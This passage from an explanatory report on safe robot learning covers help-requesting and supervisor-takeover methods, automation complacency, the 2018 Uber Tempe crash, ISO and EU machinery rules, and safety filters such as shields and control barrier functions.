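If either check fails, the robot pauses and asks the supervisor what to do, then carries out the answer and adds it to its examples. To set the confidence threshold, the algorithm tests the policy on examples held back from training and averages the confidence of its wrong predictions. It does this separately for each boundary between actions, because a single threshold can be too strict in some states and too lax in others. The supervisor can also correct a mistake afterwards by showing what the robot should have done.

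Chernova and Veloso tested this on a simulated car that drove at a fixed 60 miles per hour and had to change lanes to pass slower traffic.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations used | Time in collision after training |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor guessed what the car needed | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The car asked, using one threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The car asked, using several thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
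| The supervisor corrected mistakes afterwards | 547 | 0% |
| The car asked and the supervisor corrected | 703 | 0% |

Asking the supervisor was efficient, but it never removed all the collisions, because the car stopped asking while it was still clipping other cars as it changed lanes. Corrections fixed this, but each one came after a mistake. The car had 278 collisions during training with corrections alone, compared with 188 when it could also ask.

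In the combined method, 83% of the demonstrations came from the car's requests, but 73% of the last 100 were corrections. By then, the car made most of its remaining mistakes confidently. The supervisor, who was one of the researchers, also had an easier job than in real traffic, because the simulator paused for every question.

### Why a confidence threshold misses some errors

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions, and its supervisor always answers correctly when asked:

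| Robot's confidence | Decisions | Wrong if the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100 | 40 |
| 70% to 90% | 100 | 15 |
| Above 90% | 800 | 8 |

If the robot asks whenever its confidence is below 90%, it asks 200 times and 8 errors reach its partner. Lowering the threshold to 70% halves the requests to 100, but 23 errors get through. Raising the threshold to catch the 8 errors missed at 90% could take up to 800 more requests. Those 8 may also be the most harmful, since confidence doesn't measure how much damage a wrong choice would do.

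A robot can be very confident in a state unlike any it has seen. Chernova and Veloso describe a case where the training examples form a ring. Many algorithms are most confident in the middle of the ring, where they have no data. The distance check catches that case, but it can't catch differences the robot doesn't measure.

A familiar state can also be dangerous because the task is delicate, as when a robot moves a fork close to someone's mouth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore have the robot estimate both novelty and risk. To estimate novelty, they train several policies on different samples of the demonstrations and measure how much their actions disagree. Risk is

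Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated probability that the robot will complete the task after taking action a in state s, with later success counting for less. The robot hands over control if either number is too high. It takes control back once its own choices are close to the supervisor's and the risk is low.

In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training with both estimates, it succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when it had trained with just one of them and 57 when supervisors had decided when to step in. The robot interrupted its supervisor 0.88 times per successful training episode, compared with 1.49 interventions when the supervisor decided. But each handover lasted longer when the robot decided, so the supervisor performed about twice as many actions in total.

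Reducing interruptions matters more when one person supervises several robots. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks while people also played a card-matching game. The robots completed an average of 5.1 when people had to watch all three and choose when to intervene, even without the card game.

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds according to how often the supervisor is willing to step in. If the supervisor will step in at 1% of steps, it sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. But if 5% of states are dangerous, the robot will handle many of them alone. Its risk estimate also covers only failure at the task. A robot tutor could rate a hint as low-risk because it is certain to produce a correct feeding, even if the hint will upset the child.

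Recent work tries to improve the timing of requests for help. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) points out that a learned rule for asking goes out of date as the policy changes, and instead uses a general model that estimates the robot's progress. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trains the robot on records of which past interventions helped. The robot raised fewer unnecessary alerts and gave novices more support without making experts perform worse.

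### How rarely can a robot safely ask?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this question mathematically for mistakes that nobody can repair. At each of T steps, the robot sees a situation and either acts or asks the supervisor, whom they call a mentor. The supervisor's answer shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the robot never observes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The robot's regret is

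R = supervisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − robot's chance

A good algorithm brings R towards zero as T grows, while asking at a smaller and smaller share of steps.

The first result is that no algorithm can do this in general. Suppose there are two possible actions and 10,000 kinds of situation, and knowing the right action in one kind doesn't help with the others. A robot that runs for a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions must guess in at least 90% of cases, and half its guesses are wrong. If each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the robot has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas a supervisor who knew all the right actions would certainly avoid it.

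The second result is more encouraging. It applies if the supervisor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives every policy in the family (or in a smaller set that approximates it) a weight, and sometimes asks a question at random. Policies that disagree with the answer lose weight.
2. At other steps it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and looks up the action that policy recommends.
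3. It searches its past questions for a similar situation in which the supervisor chose that same action. If it finds one, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the search limits how bad each mistake can be. The search is stricter than Chernova and Veloso's distance check, which accepts any nearby example even if the supervisor did something different there.

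The proof needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, π is the supervisor's policy, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations. The constant L limits how quickly the danger can grow with distance. So copying what the supervisor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what they would do now.

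This is hard to guarantee around people. A supervisor may see a child's frown that the robot cannot detect, and so choose different actions in situations that look identical to the robot. The proof also assumes that the supervisor follows a fixed policy and always answers when asked. Because regret compares the robot with the supervisor, a robot with low regret can still act badly if the supervisor is careless.

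The guaranteed fall in questions can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. To halve the bound, the robot must run 64 times as long with one number, 1,024 times as long with two, and over four trillion times as long with ten. The robot tutor's state had 210 numbers. This is a worst-case bound, so a real robot might ask far fewer questions.

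A useful robot must get something done as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to robots that seek reward. They prove that a robot can approach its supervisor's average reward while the share of actions it asks about falls towards zero, even if the world has infinitely many states and never resets. They compare the robot with what the supervisor would have achieved from the same starting point, so a robot that breaks something still counts as having failed even if it behaves perfectly afterwards.

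*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead handles unfamiliar situations with a learner that believes rewards could be as low as a large negative number −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the learner is used to good rewards, it expects that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot. Whenever its expected future reward drops to −1 or below, a supervisor takes the next step. The supervisor needs to know only one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

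The learner also hands over control at random so that it can learn what its supervisors know. At step t it does this with probability t^(−1/3), and each handover lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, these random handovers would leave a supervisor in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and about a quarter of the time around step one billion. In return, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner eventually does about as well as its best supervisor almost all the time, and that it won't be the first to cause any event that a sufficiently simple rule can detect. The learner is an idealisation, because no computer can calculate its beliefs exactly.

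### Letting the supervisor take over

In the second arrangement, a person decides when the robot needs help. Dogged Learning, which Daniel Grollman and Odest Jenkins published in 2007, is close to the first arrangement. According to Chernova and Veloso, a robot using Dogged Learning shows the teacher how certain it is about parts of the task, and the teacher chooses whether to demonstrate more.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the supervisor alone decide when to take over. In its driving experiments, the supervisor turned the steering wheel to take control when the car seemed to be in danger, drove back to safety, then pressed a button to return control. The policy started from ordinary demonstrations, and all later examples came from these recoveries. In the original DAgger, the supervisor may have to steer while the car sometimes doesn't respond to their steering.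 Kelly and colleagues argue that people steer less naturally then, so the robot learns from worse examples.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car driving among simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, while a policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. They caution that the test involved very little driving. The experiment also needed two people, because a separate safety driver monitored the car throughout.

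A robot can also learn from takeovers when to ask for help. Each time the supervisor took over, Kelly and colleagues recorded how much several copies of the policy disagreed, and they used the later records to set a threshold for disagreement. In simulation, cars that started in states above this threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it.

Any error the robot makes before the supervisor reacts still affects the world. Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise danger and respond. Late takeovers also provide worse training data. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who steps in only after error has built up to a certain level. A car that learns from such a person may get many examples of escaping near-collisions but few of avoiding them.

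*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, which combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task such as inserting a memory card. The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over if it gets stuck or is heading for trouble. A separate model uses camera images to detect when the task is complete and gives a reward. The robot learns from its own attempts as well as from the takeovers, so it can improve on the person's technique.

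The robots succeeded in all 100 test runs on each of 12 tasks. Training took one to two and a half hours on all but one task. Policies that only imitated people had an average success rate of 49.7%, in most cases with the same amount of human help. On the tasks where Luo and colleagues plot the share of steps under human control, it fell to zero during training. Human corrections were essential for some tasks. Without them, and with about ten times as many demonstrations, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard.

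A robot that succeeds a hundred times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%. In HIL-SERL, the robot also explores with random actions, and for tasks involving contact, Luo and colleagues rely on a low-level controller to keep those actions safe. The person mainly helps the robot learn faster.

Newer systems need less human control. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses software to detect when the robot is stuck and help it recover. It reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and a higher success rate. In tests of its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), the average success rate was 89.67%, and people controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. Software replaced most of that human control, since people and software together controlled the robot for 56.04% of steps. On some tasks, software alone could not produce new successes, and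 a person had to step in.

*BEE* (2026) learns which parts of a person's corrections are consistent and follows those more closely. A person may be precise about the height of a gripper but careless about its angle, whereas RECAP treated every correction as good. BEE's average success rate across four tasks was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for the next best method.

### What watching does to attention

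If a robot depends on its supervisor to spot trouble, the supervisor must keep watching even after an hour without intervening, so a low intervention rate does not show that they are free to do something else. People are bad at keeping watch like this, and researchers call the resulting lapses automation complacency.

In a classic experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people in a flight simulator do two tasks by hand while also watching for failures in an automated system that monitored the engines. They caught only about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four in five when it alternated between high and low. People who had no other tasks caught nearly all of them.

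As a learning robot's errors become rarer, its supervisor may miss a larger share of them. Robots that ask for help add to this danger because they free the supervisor to do other work, so the supervisor may not be watching when a robot makes a confident mistake.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49. She was walking her bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US government agency, investigated. This timeline comes from two summaries of its findings, Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* and *Blind Spot*:

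| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected Herzberg. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, and it restarted its tracking each time it changed the classification, so it did not predict her path. |
| 1.5 | She was partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer around her as if she were a stationary object. |
| 1.2 | The software had recognised that a collision was imminent. The car was travelling at 40 miles per hour and began to slow gradually. |
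| 0.2 | The software alerted the driver, who took the wheel. |

Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. The developers had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking, which Streetsblog USA reports was incompatible with Uber's system at the time. This left the driver as the only protection in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the driver had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes. She was looking down towards her phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

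The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about automation complacency. Fortune reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. Uber told investigators that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

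Both arrangements failed in this crash. The driver didn't see the danger, and the software alerted the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, so an attentive driver might have had time to stop.

The comparison with learning robots has limits. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the car was changing its policy as it drove, so the crash is not evidence about exploration. A car in traffic may also be unable to stop safely and wait for an answer, as a slow robot arm often can. But a learning robot may be harder to supervise, because its weaknesses change with its policy.

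### Appropriateness, adaptivity and autonomy with partial supervision

Both arrangements protect the partner less than SPARC does with an attentive supervisor. A robot that asks when unsure will still act on mistakes it is confident about, and a robot that relies on takeover will begin every mistake before the supervisor can stop it. A hurtful remark is hard to take back, so asking suits a robot tutor better than takeover, provided the tutor can wait for the answer without harm.

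Adaptivity is the main strength of both. The supervisor helps in the states where the policy is weak, and HIL-SERL shows that a robot can reach near-perfect performance on a narrow task with a couple of hours of such help. The evidence comes mostly from handling objects and driving, and it doesn't show that a robot can learn to treat different people differently in this way.

Takeover methods make a robot look more autonomous than it is, because a supervisor who intervenes in 1% of steps may still have to watch the other 99%. A robot that asks for help saves the supervisor attention as well as effort, so one person can look after several robots, as in the card-game experiment. However, the robot won't ask for help with errors it doesn't detect, so a designer who relies on asking must accept those errors or limit their harm in some other way.

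## What physical and legal limits apply whatever the robot has learned?

Engineers can limit the harm from a robot's mistakes without having to predict them. A light arm that moves slowly is unlikely to break a bone, whatever its policy. Padding, caps on speed and force, and sensors that stop the robot when someone comes close also work regardless of the policy. Engineers can build these protections into the hardware or a separate safety controller, where learning cannot alter them.

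Many of the limits come from standards for industrial robots. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. As The Robot Report explains, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's requirements.

Neither document covers a robot tutor. ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public from ISO 10218's rules on robot installations, and its summary in *Robotics* (2025) also excludes healthcare. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots in homes, schools and hospitals, and its published edition dates from 2014. The final draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, bases its requirements on the conditions under which people and robots touch. ISO had not published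 the replacement as of September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

### Limiting force and pressure

Under power and force limiting, a robot may bump into someone as long as the blow transfers little enough energy. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how this becomes a speed cap. The calculation treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness k, which can take a force of at most F. Pressing the spring that hard stores an energy of F²/2k. The energy of the collision must not exceed this amount, so the robot's speed can be at most

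v = F / √(km), where m = m_r × m_h / (m_r + m_h)

Here m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass that each contributes to the impact.

Suppose part of the body can take a force of 150 newtons, about the weight of a 15 kg object, and has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kg. These values are only illustrative, since the real limits differ from one part of the body to another.

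| Effective mass of the robot | Speed cap | Speed cap with padding that halves the stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.96 m/s | 1.36 m/s |
| 4 kg | 0.50 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| 16 kg | 0.28 m/s | 0.40 m/s |

Low mass and soft surfaces therefore let a robot work faster at the same level of risk. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, take a simpler approach and recommend a maximum of 0.5 m/s near people, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily (北京日报) interview with one of the drafters. A single speed limit is easy to check, but 0.5 m/s would be too fast for the 16 kg robot in the table.

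According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, ISO 10218 limits pressure as well as force, and the pressure limit is particularly important for sharp edges. A push of 100 newtons exerts 5 newtons per square centimetre through 20 square centimetres of padding, but 1,000 newtons per square centimetre through a screwdriver tip of a tenth of a square centimetre. IBF Solutions also distinguishes between blows that push a body part away and blows that trap it. A trapped hand cannot move away, so the robot must also limit how hard its motors keep pressing after the impact.

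If a robot learns to use a new tool or carry heavier objects, a limit that engineers worked out for its empty gripper may no longer be safe.

### Keeping a safe distance

Speed and separation monitoring is meant to prevent a moving robot from touching anyone. Sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot brakes early enough to be still by the time anyone could reach it. The smallest gap that allows this is the protective separation distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) lists its parts, which add up to

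S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at speed v_r. The robot takes time T_r to react and T_s to stop, and travels distance S_s while braking. The other terms are margins. C allows for how far a person can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect them, while Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

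Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed designers assume if they do not measure it, while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

- The person walks for the full 0.4 seconds and covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it starts to brake.
- Its average speed while braking is 0.5 m/s, so it covers another 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m.

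The gap must be at least 0.89 m before any margins are added. The person's own walking accounts for 72% of it, so it helps a lot if the robot stops quickly. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot took 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.43 seconds to stop, and the person's movement alone required a gap of 0.85 m.

Published safety distances can be too short because they assume too little braking distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a distance of 0.236 m, excluding sensor margins, for the UR10e, a collaborative arm with a top speed of 5 m/s. The calculation assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and travels 5 cm while stopping. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds travels 25 cm, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m.

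The cost of all this is floor space. Imagine that the robot in the worked example is an arm that can reach 0.8 m in every direction, which covers about 2 square metres. If it may move towards anyone at any time, people must stay out of a circle whose radius is the arm's reach plus the separation distance. With equally strong brakes at every speed, the figures before margins are:

| Robot's speed | Separation distance | Area that people must stay out of |
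|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | 1.92 m | 23.2 m² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.89 m | 9.0 m² |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.49 m | 5.2 m² |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.31 m | 3.9 m² |

At 1.0 m/s, the arm needs four and a half times the area it can reach. Margins of 0.2 m would increase the area needed to 11.2 square metres. A slower robot needs less room partly because it stops sooner, so the person walks less far before it stops.

Designers can recover some of this space by changing the robot's speed as people move. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common three-zone arrangement in which the robot runs at full speed, slows down or stops depending on where the person is. Many factories use a light curtain, which stops the robot as soon as someone crosses it. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), robots that track people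 continuously can keep working with someone only about 0.2 m away. The planner in *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) predicts where a person will move and accounts for the resulting slowdowns when it chooses a path.

The separation distance depends on the sensors, the brakes and the person, not on the policy, so unlike test results it stays valid when the robot learns something. The guarantee fails if any of its assumptions is wrong. For example, a child who runs at 3 m/s would need a separation of 1.45 m instead of 0.89 m, and the sensors may not see a child behind a cupboard in time.

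Some jobs also require contact. A robot that helps a patient stand up cannot keep its distance, so its designers have to rely on limits on force and pressure.

### When an emergency stop is dangerous

An emergency stop usually cuts the power to a robot's motors or stops them. This works well for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. If a 47 kg humanoid such as the Unitree H1 falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, it releases about 320 joules, compared with the limit of 0.45 joules in the contact example above. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but the emergency stop could still cause a serious injury.

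A robot supporting a patient has a similar problem. The patient may fall if the robot's arms go limp, or get stuck halfway out of a chair if they lock. It would be safer for the robot to lower the patient into the chair before stopping, or for a humanoid to crouch before switching off. Both movements require working software, so if a learned policy also controls the robot's balance, engineers need a separate controller that can take over when that policy fails.

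Standards for these robots are unfinished. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stay upright by themselves. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover robots that could become unstable without power. In 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts send comments. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, describes a three-year process that began in July 2025, so the standard should not appear before mid-2028. It will apply only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a school.

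### What European law will require

Standards are mostly voluntary, but the law can make safety requirements compulsory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which includes robots that keep learning. Their control systems must meet three requirements:

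- They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Fixed limits on an arm's joints can enforce the movement space. The task is harder to enforce, and if a manufacturer defines it as "helping around the house", this rule excludes very little.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety decisions. The manufacturer must arrange for the data to be kept for a year, solely to show national authorities that the machine complies. A robot tutor would not have to record why it chose a remark.
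- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The regulation does not require a chance to cancel each action in advance, as SPARC provides.

Under another rule, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions when assessing the risks, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A robot may therefore learn when to give a hint, but it may not learn to brake later for people. The risk assessment must also cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve.

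The regulation requires outside assessment for the category of self-evolving systems that perform a safety function themselves, such as detecting people. A policy that only chooses tasks, with a fixed system to stop the robot, would not fall into this category just because it is learned.

The law's safety requirements are mandatory, but if current technology cannot meet one, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. Manufacturers also lack finished standards that would show them how to comply. According to a guide cited by Le Fil Robotique, ISO had published none of the five texts on humanoid and legged robots that the guide covered.

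In July 2026 the European Union amended the regulation but left the January date unchanged. The amendment exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to the wording reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. These will cover human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents, among other things.

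### Harms that the rules miss

A robot can obey every limit on speed and force and still humiliate a child, and engineers have no unit for embarrassment comparable to the one they use for force.

The Machinery Regulation also covers some social behaviour. Manufacturers must reduce operators' psychological stress and, where relevant, adapt self-evolving machines to respond to people appropriately and explain the machines' planned actions. They must also avoid designs that require long periods of concentrated monitoring, which discourages robots that need a supervisor's constant attention.

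But the regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, which describes the supervisor better than the child. Another provision covers psychological stress from interacting with a machine and isn't limited to operators. However, it appears among the rules on moving parts, so it fits an arm that swings alarmingly close to someone much better than it fits a hurtful remark.

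Research has a similar bias. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to social and ethical questions.

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard to limit some social harms from humanoids that work closely with people, including in childcare and care for the elderly. Stan (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot ethics standard* that it would bar robots from encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on them and require users' consent before any intimate contact. Each robot would also need a single control that turns off its emotional mode.

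An inspector can easily check that such a switch exists, but would find it much harder to decide whether a robot encourages dependence, because a lonely person may become attached to a robot that is merely polite. The proposal, as Stan describes it, also does nothing to prevent a robot tutor from giving a wrong hint or praising a child at a bad moment.

The European Machinery Regulation does not apply to machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, where many learning robots first meet people. Companies may also show non-compliant machines at trade fairs and demonstrations if a sign states that the machines do not comply and the companies take adequate measures to protect people.

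### Appropriateness, adaptivity and autonomy under fixed limits

Fixed limits provide strong physical protection starting with the robot's first action, even if its supervisor isn't paying attention. They contribute almost nothing to the other parts of appropriateness, and they can make the robot less useful, for instance by slowing it so much that it hands over an object too late.

Because the limits prevent the robot from hitting anyone hard, it can learn by trying unfamiliar movements at much lower risk. They do not make it more adaptive, and it will never discover a technique that requires more speed than the cap allows. The limits can also vary somewhat from person to person. If sensors detect a patient approaching at 0.5 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s, the separation distance in the worked example falls from 0.89 m to 0.45 m.

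A robot has high autonomy in an empty room, since nobody has to approve its actions. In a busy hospital corridor, a robot that must keep 0.89 m from everyone may stand still for much of the day. Many of those stops will be unnecessary, because a simple distance rule treats a nurse who is about to turn into a side room like one who is about to walk into the robot.

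## Can software block unsafe actions while the robot explores?

Fixed limits on speed and distance apply to every movement, including harmless ones. A safety filter is more selective because it checks each action the learner proposes and replaces only those that could be dangerous. It works as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The filter uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict where the action could lead.
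3. If every predicted outcome lies in the safe set, the robot carries out the action.
4. Otherwise the filter substitutes an action that keeps the robot in the safe set.

The safe set contains only states from which the robot can always stay within its safety limits. A robot rushing towards a wall 10 cm away is already outside the safe set if it can no longer stop in time.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain why this can give a hard guarantee that no violation occurs at any step. If the robot starts in the safe set, and every action it takes leads to a state where another safe action exists, it never has to leave the set. The filter may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The guarantee holds however the learner works and however badly it performs, provided the model covers everything relevant to safety that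 the robot and its surroundings might do.

Engineers have four main ways of building such a filter, and they differ in what the designer has to know beforehand.

### Shields computed from logical rules

A shield enforces rules about sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank whose valve, each time it opens or closes, must stay that way for at least three seconds. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out.

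The shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres and no water flowed out, the level could reach 100 before the valve was allowed to close, so an alarm at 99 litres would come too late.

The algorithm finds such limits by treating the problem as a game between the controller, which chooses actions, and an opponent, which chooses the worst events that the model allows. It works out the states from which the controller can always avoid breaking a rule, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block no action unnecessarily, given the model. The tank's game had 602 states, and computing its shield took less than a second.

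A shield could also enforce some social rules, but only if somebody thinks of them first. For example, the rule "no congratulations for three seconds after an animal dies" would stop the SPARC tutor from congratulating a child whose bird had just died.

The number of states in the game can grow exponentially as the designer adds variables or longer rules, so shields suit problems that need few discrete states. The designer can leave anything that does not appear in the rules out of the model, which helps a lot with a robot tutor whose full state has 210 numbers. If something happens that the model excludes, the guarantee no longer applies.

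### Barrier functions

Distances and speeds change continuously, so designers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safely inside its limits, zero at the edge and negative outside. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form of the filter. The state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the command to the robot. The filter picks the command closest to the learner's proposal that satisfies

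∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The condition lets h fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. The number α, called the gain, sets how fast h may fall.

Suppose a person stands 0.9 m from a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m away. Let h be the distance minus 0.5 m, so h = 0.4 m, and let α be 1 per second. If the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v. The condition is then −v ≥ −0.4, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.4 m/s. If the learner proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.4 m/s. The limit falls as the robot gets closer, to 0.2 m/s at a distance of 0.7 m.

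If the person walks towards the robot at 0.2 m/s, the gap closes at v + 0.2, so the condition becomes v + 0.2 ≤ 0.4 and the cap halves to 0.2 m/s. The filter applies this lower cap only if its model includes the person's movement. If it treats the person as standing still, it still allows 0.4 m/s, and the gap closes at 0.6 m/s. The table shows what happens if the learner keeps proposing 1.0 m/s and the robot can back away.

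| Time (seconds) | Distance if the person stands still | Distance if the person walks and the filter allows for it | Distance if the person walks and the filter does not allow for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 m | 0.90 m | 0.90 m |
| 1 | 0.65 m | 0.65 m | 0.52 m |
| 2 | 0.55 m | 0.55 m | 0.38 m |
| 3 | 0.52 m | 0.52 m | 0.33 m |

In the last case, the robot breaks its limit after 1.1 seconds. It then backs away, but too slowly, and the distance settles at 0.3 m. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) describes the general form of this partial failure, in which a robot subject to disturbances stays within a looser version of the safe set. If the robot couldn't back away at all, the person would walk into it.

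With a gain of α = 5, the robot in the last case would end up only 4 cm inside the limit instead of 20 cm. But the filter would let the robot approach a stationary person at the full 1.0 m/s until they were 0.7 m apart, and the robot would then have to brake sharply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a similar setting to adjust a filter between intervening early and intervening only at the edge of the safe set.

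The example also assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that the command must affect the rate of change of h directly. A speed command does this for distance, but a motor force affects distance only by first changing the speed. The barrier for a force-controlled robot therefore has to include speed as well as distance.

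A real robot's brakes may also be too weak. If they can slow it by 2 m/s every second, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 0.56 m to stop. With only 0.4 m left before the limit, the filter has no safe command to choose. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests for where a valid command exists, but only for systems with linear equations. The paper also identifies conflicts that no choice of gain can remove.

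A barrier filter runs quickly because each decision is a small optimisation problem. Finding a suitable h is harder and can take time exponential in the number of quantities that describe the robot.

### Reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set directly. Like a shield, it treats safety as a game against the worst possible opponent, but it handles continuous movement. For each state, it calculates how far inside its limits the robot could stay if it always took the best action while disturbances, such as wind, were always as harmful as possible. The safe set is every state where this margin is zero or more. The learner can take any action inside the set, but at the edge a precomputed safe action replaces its choice.

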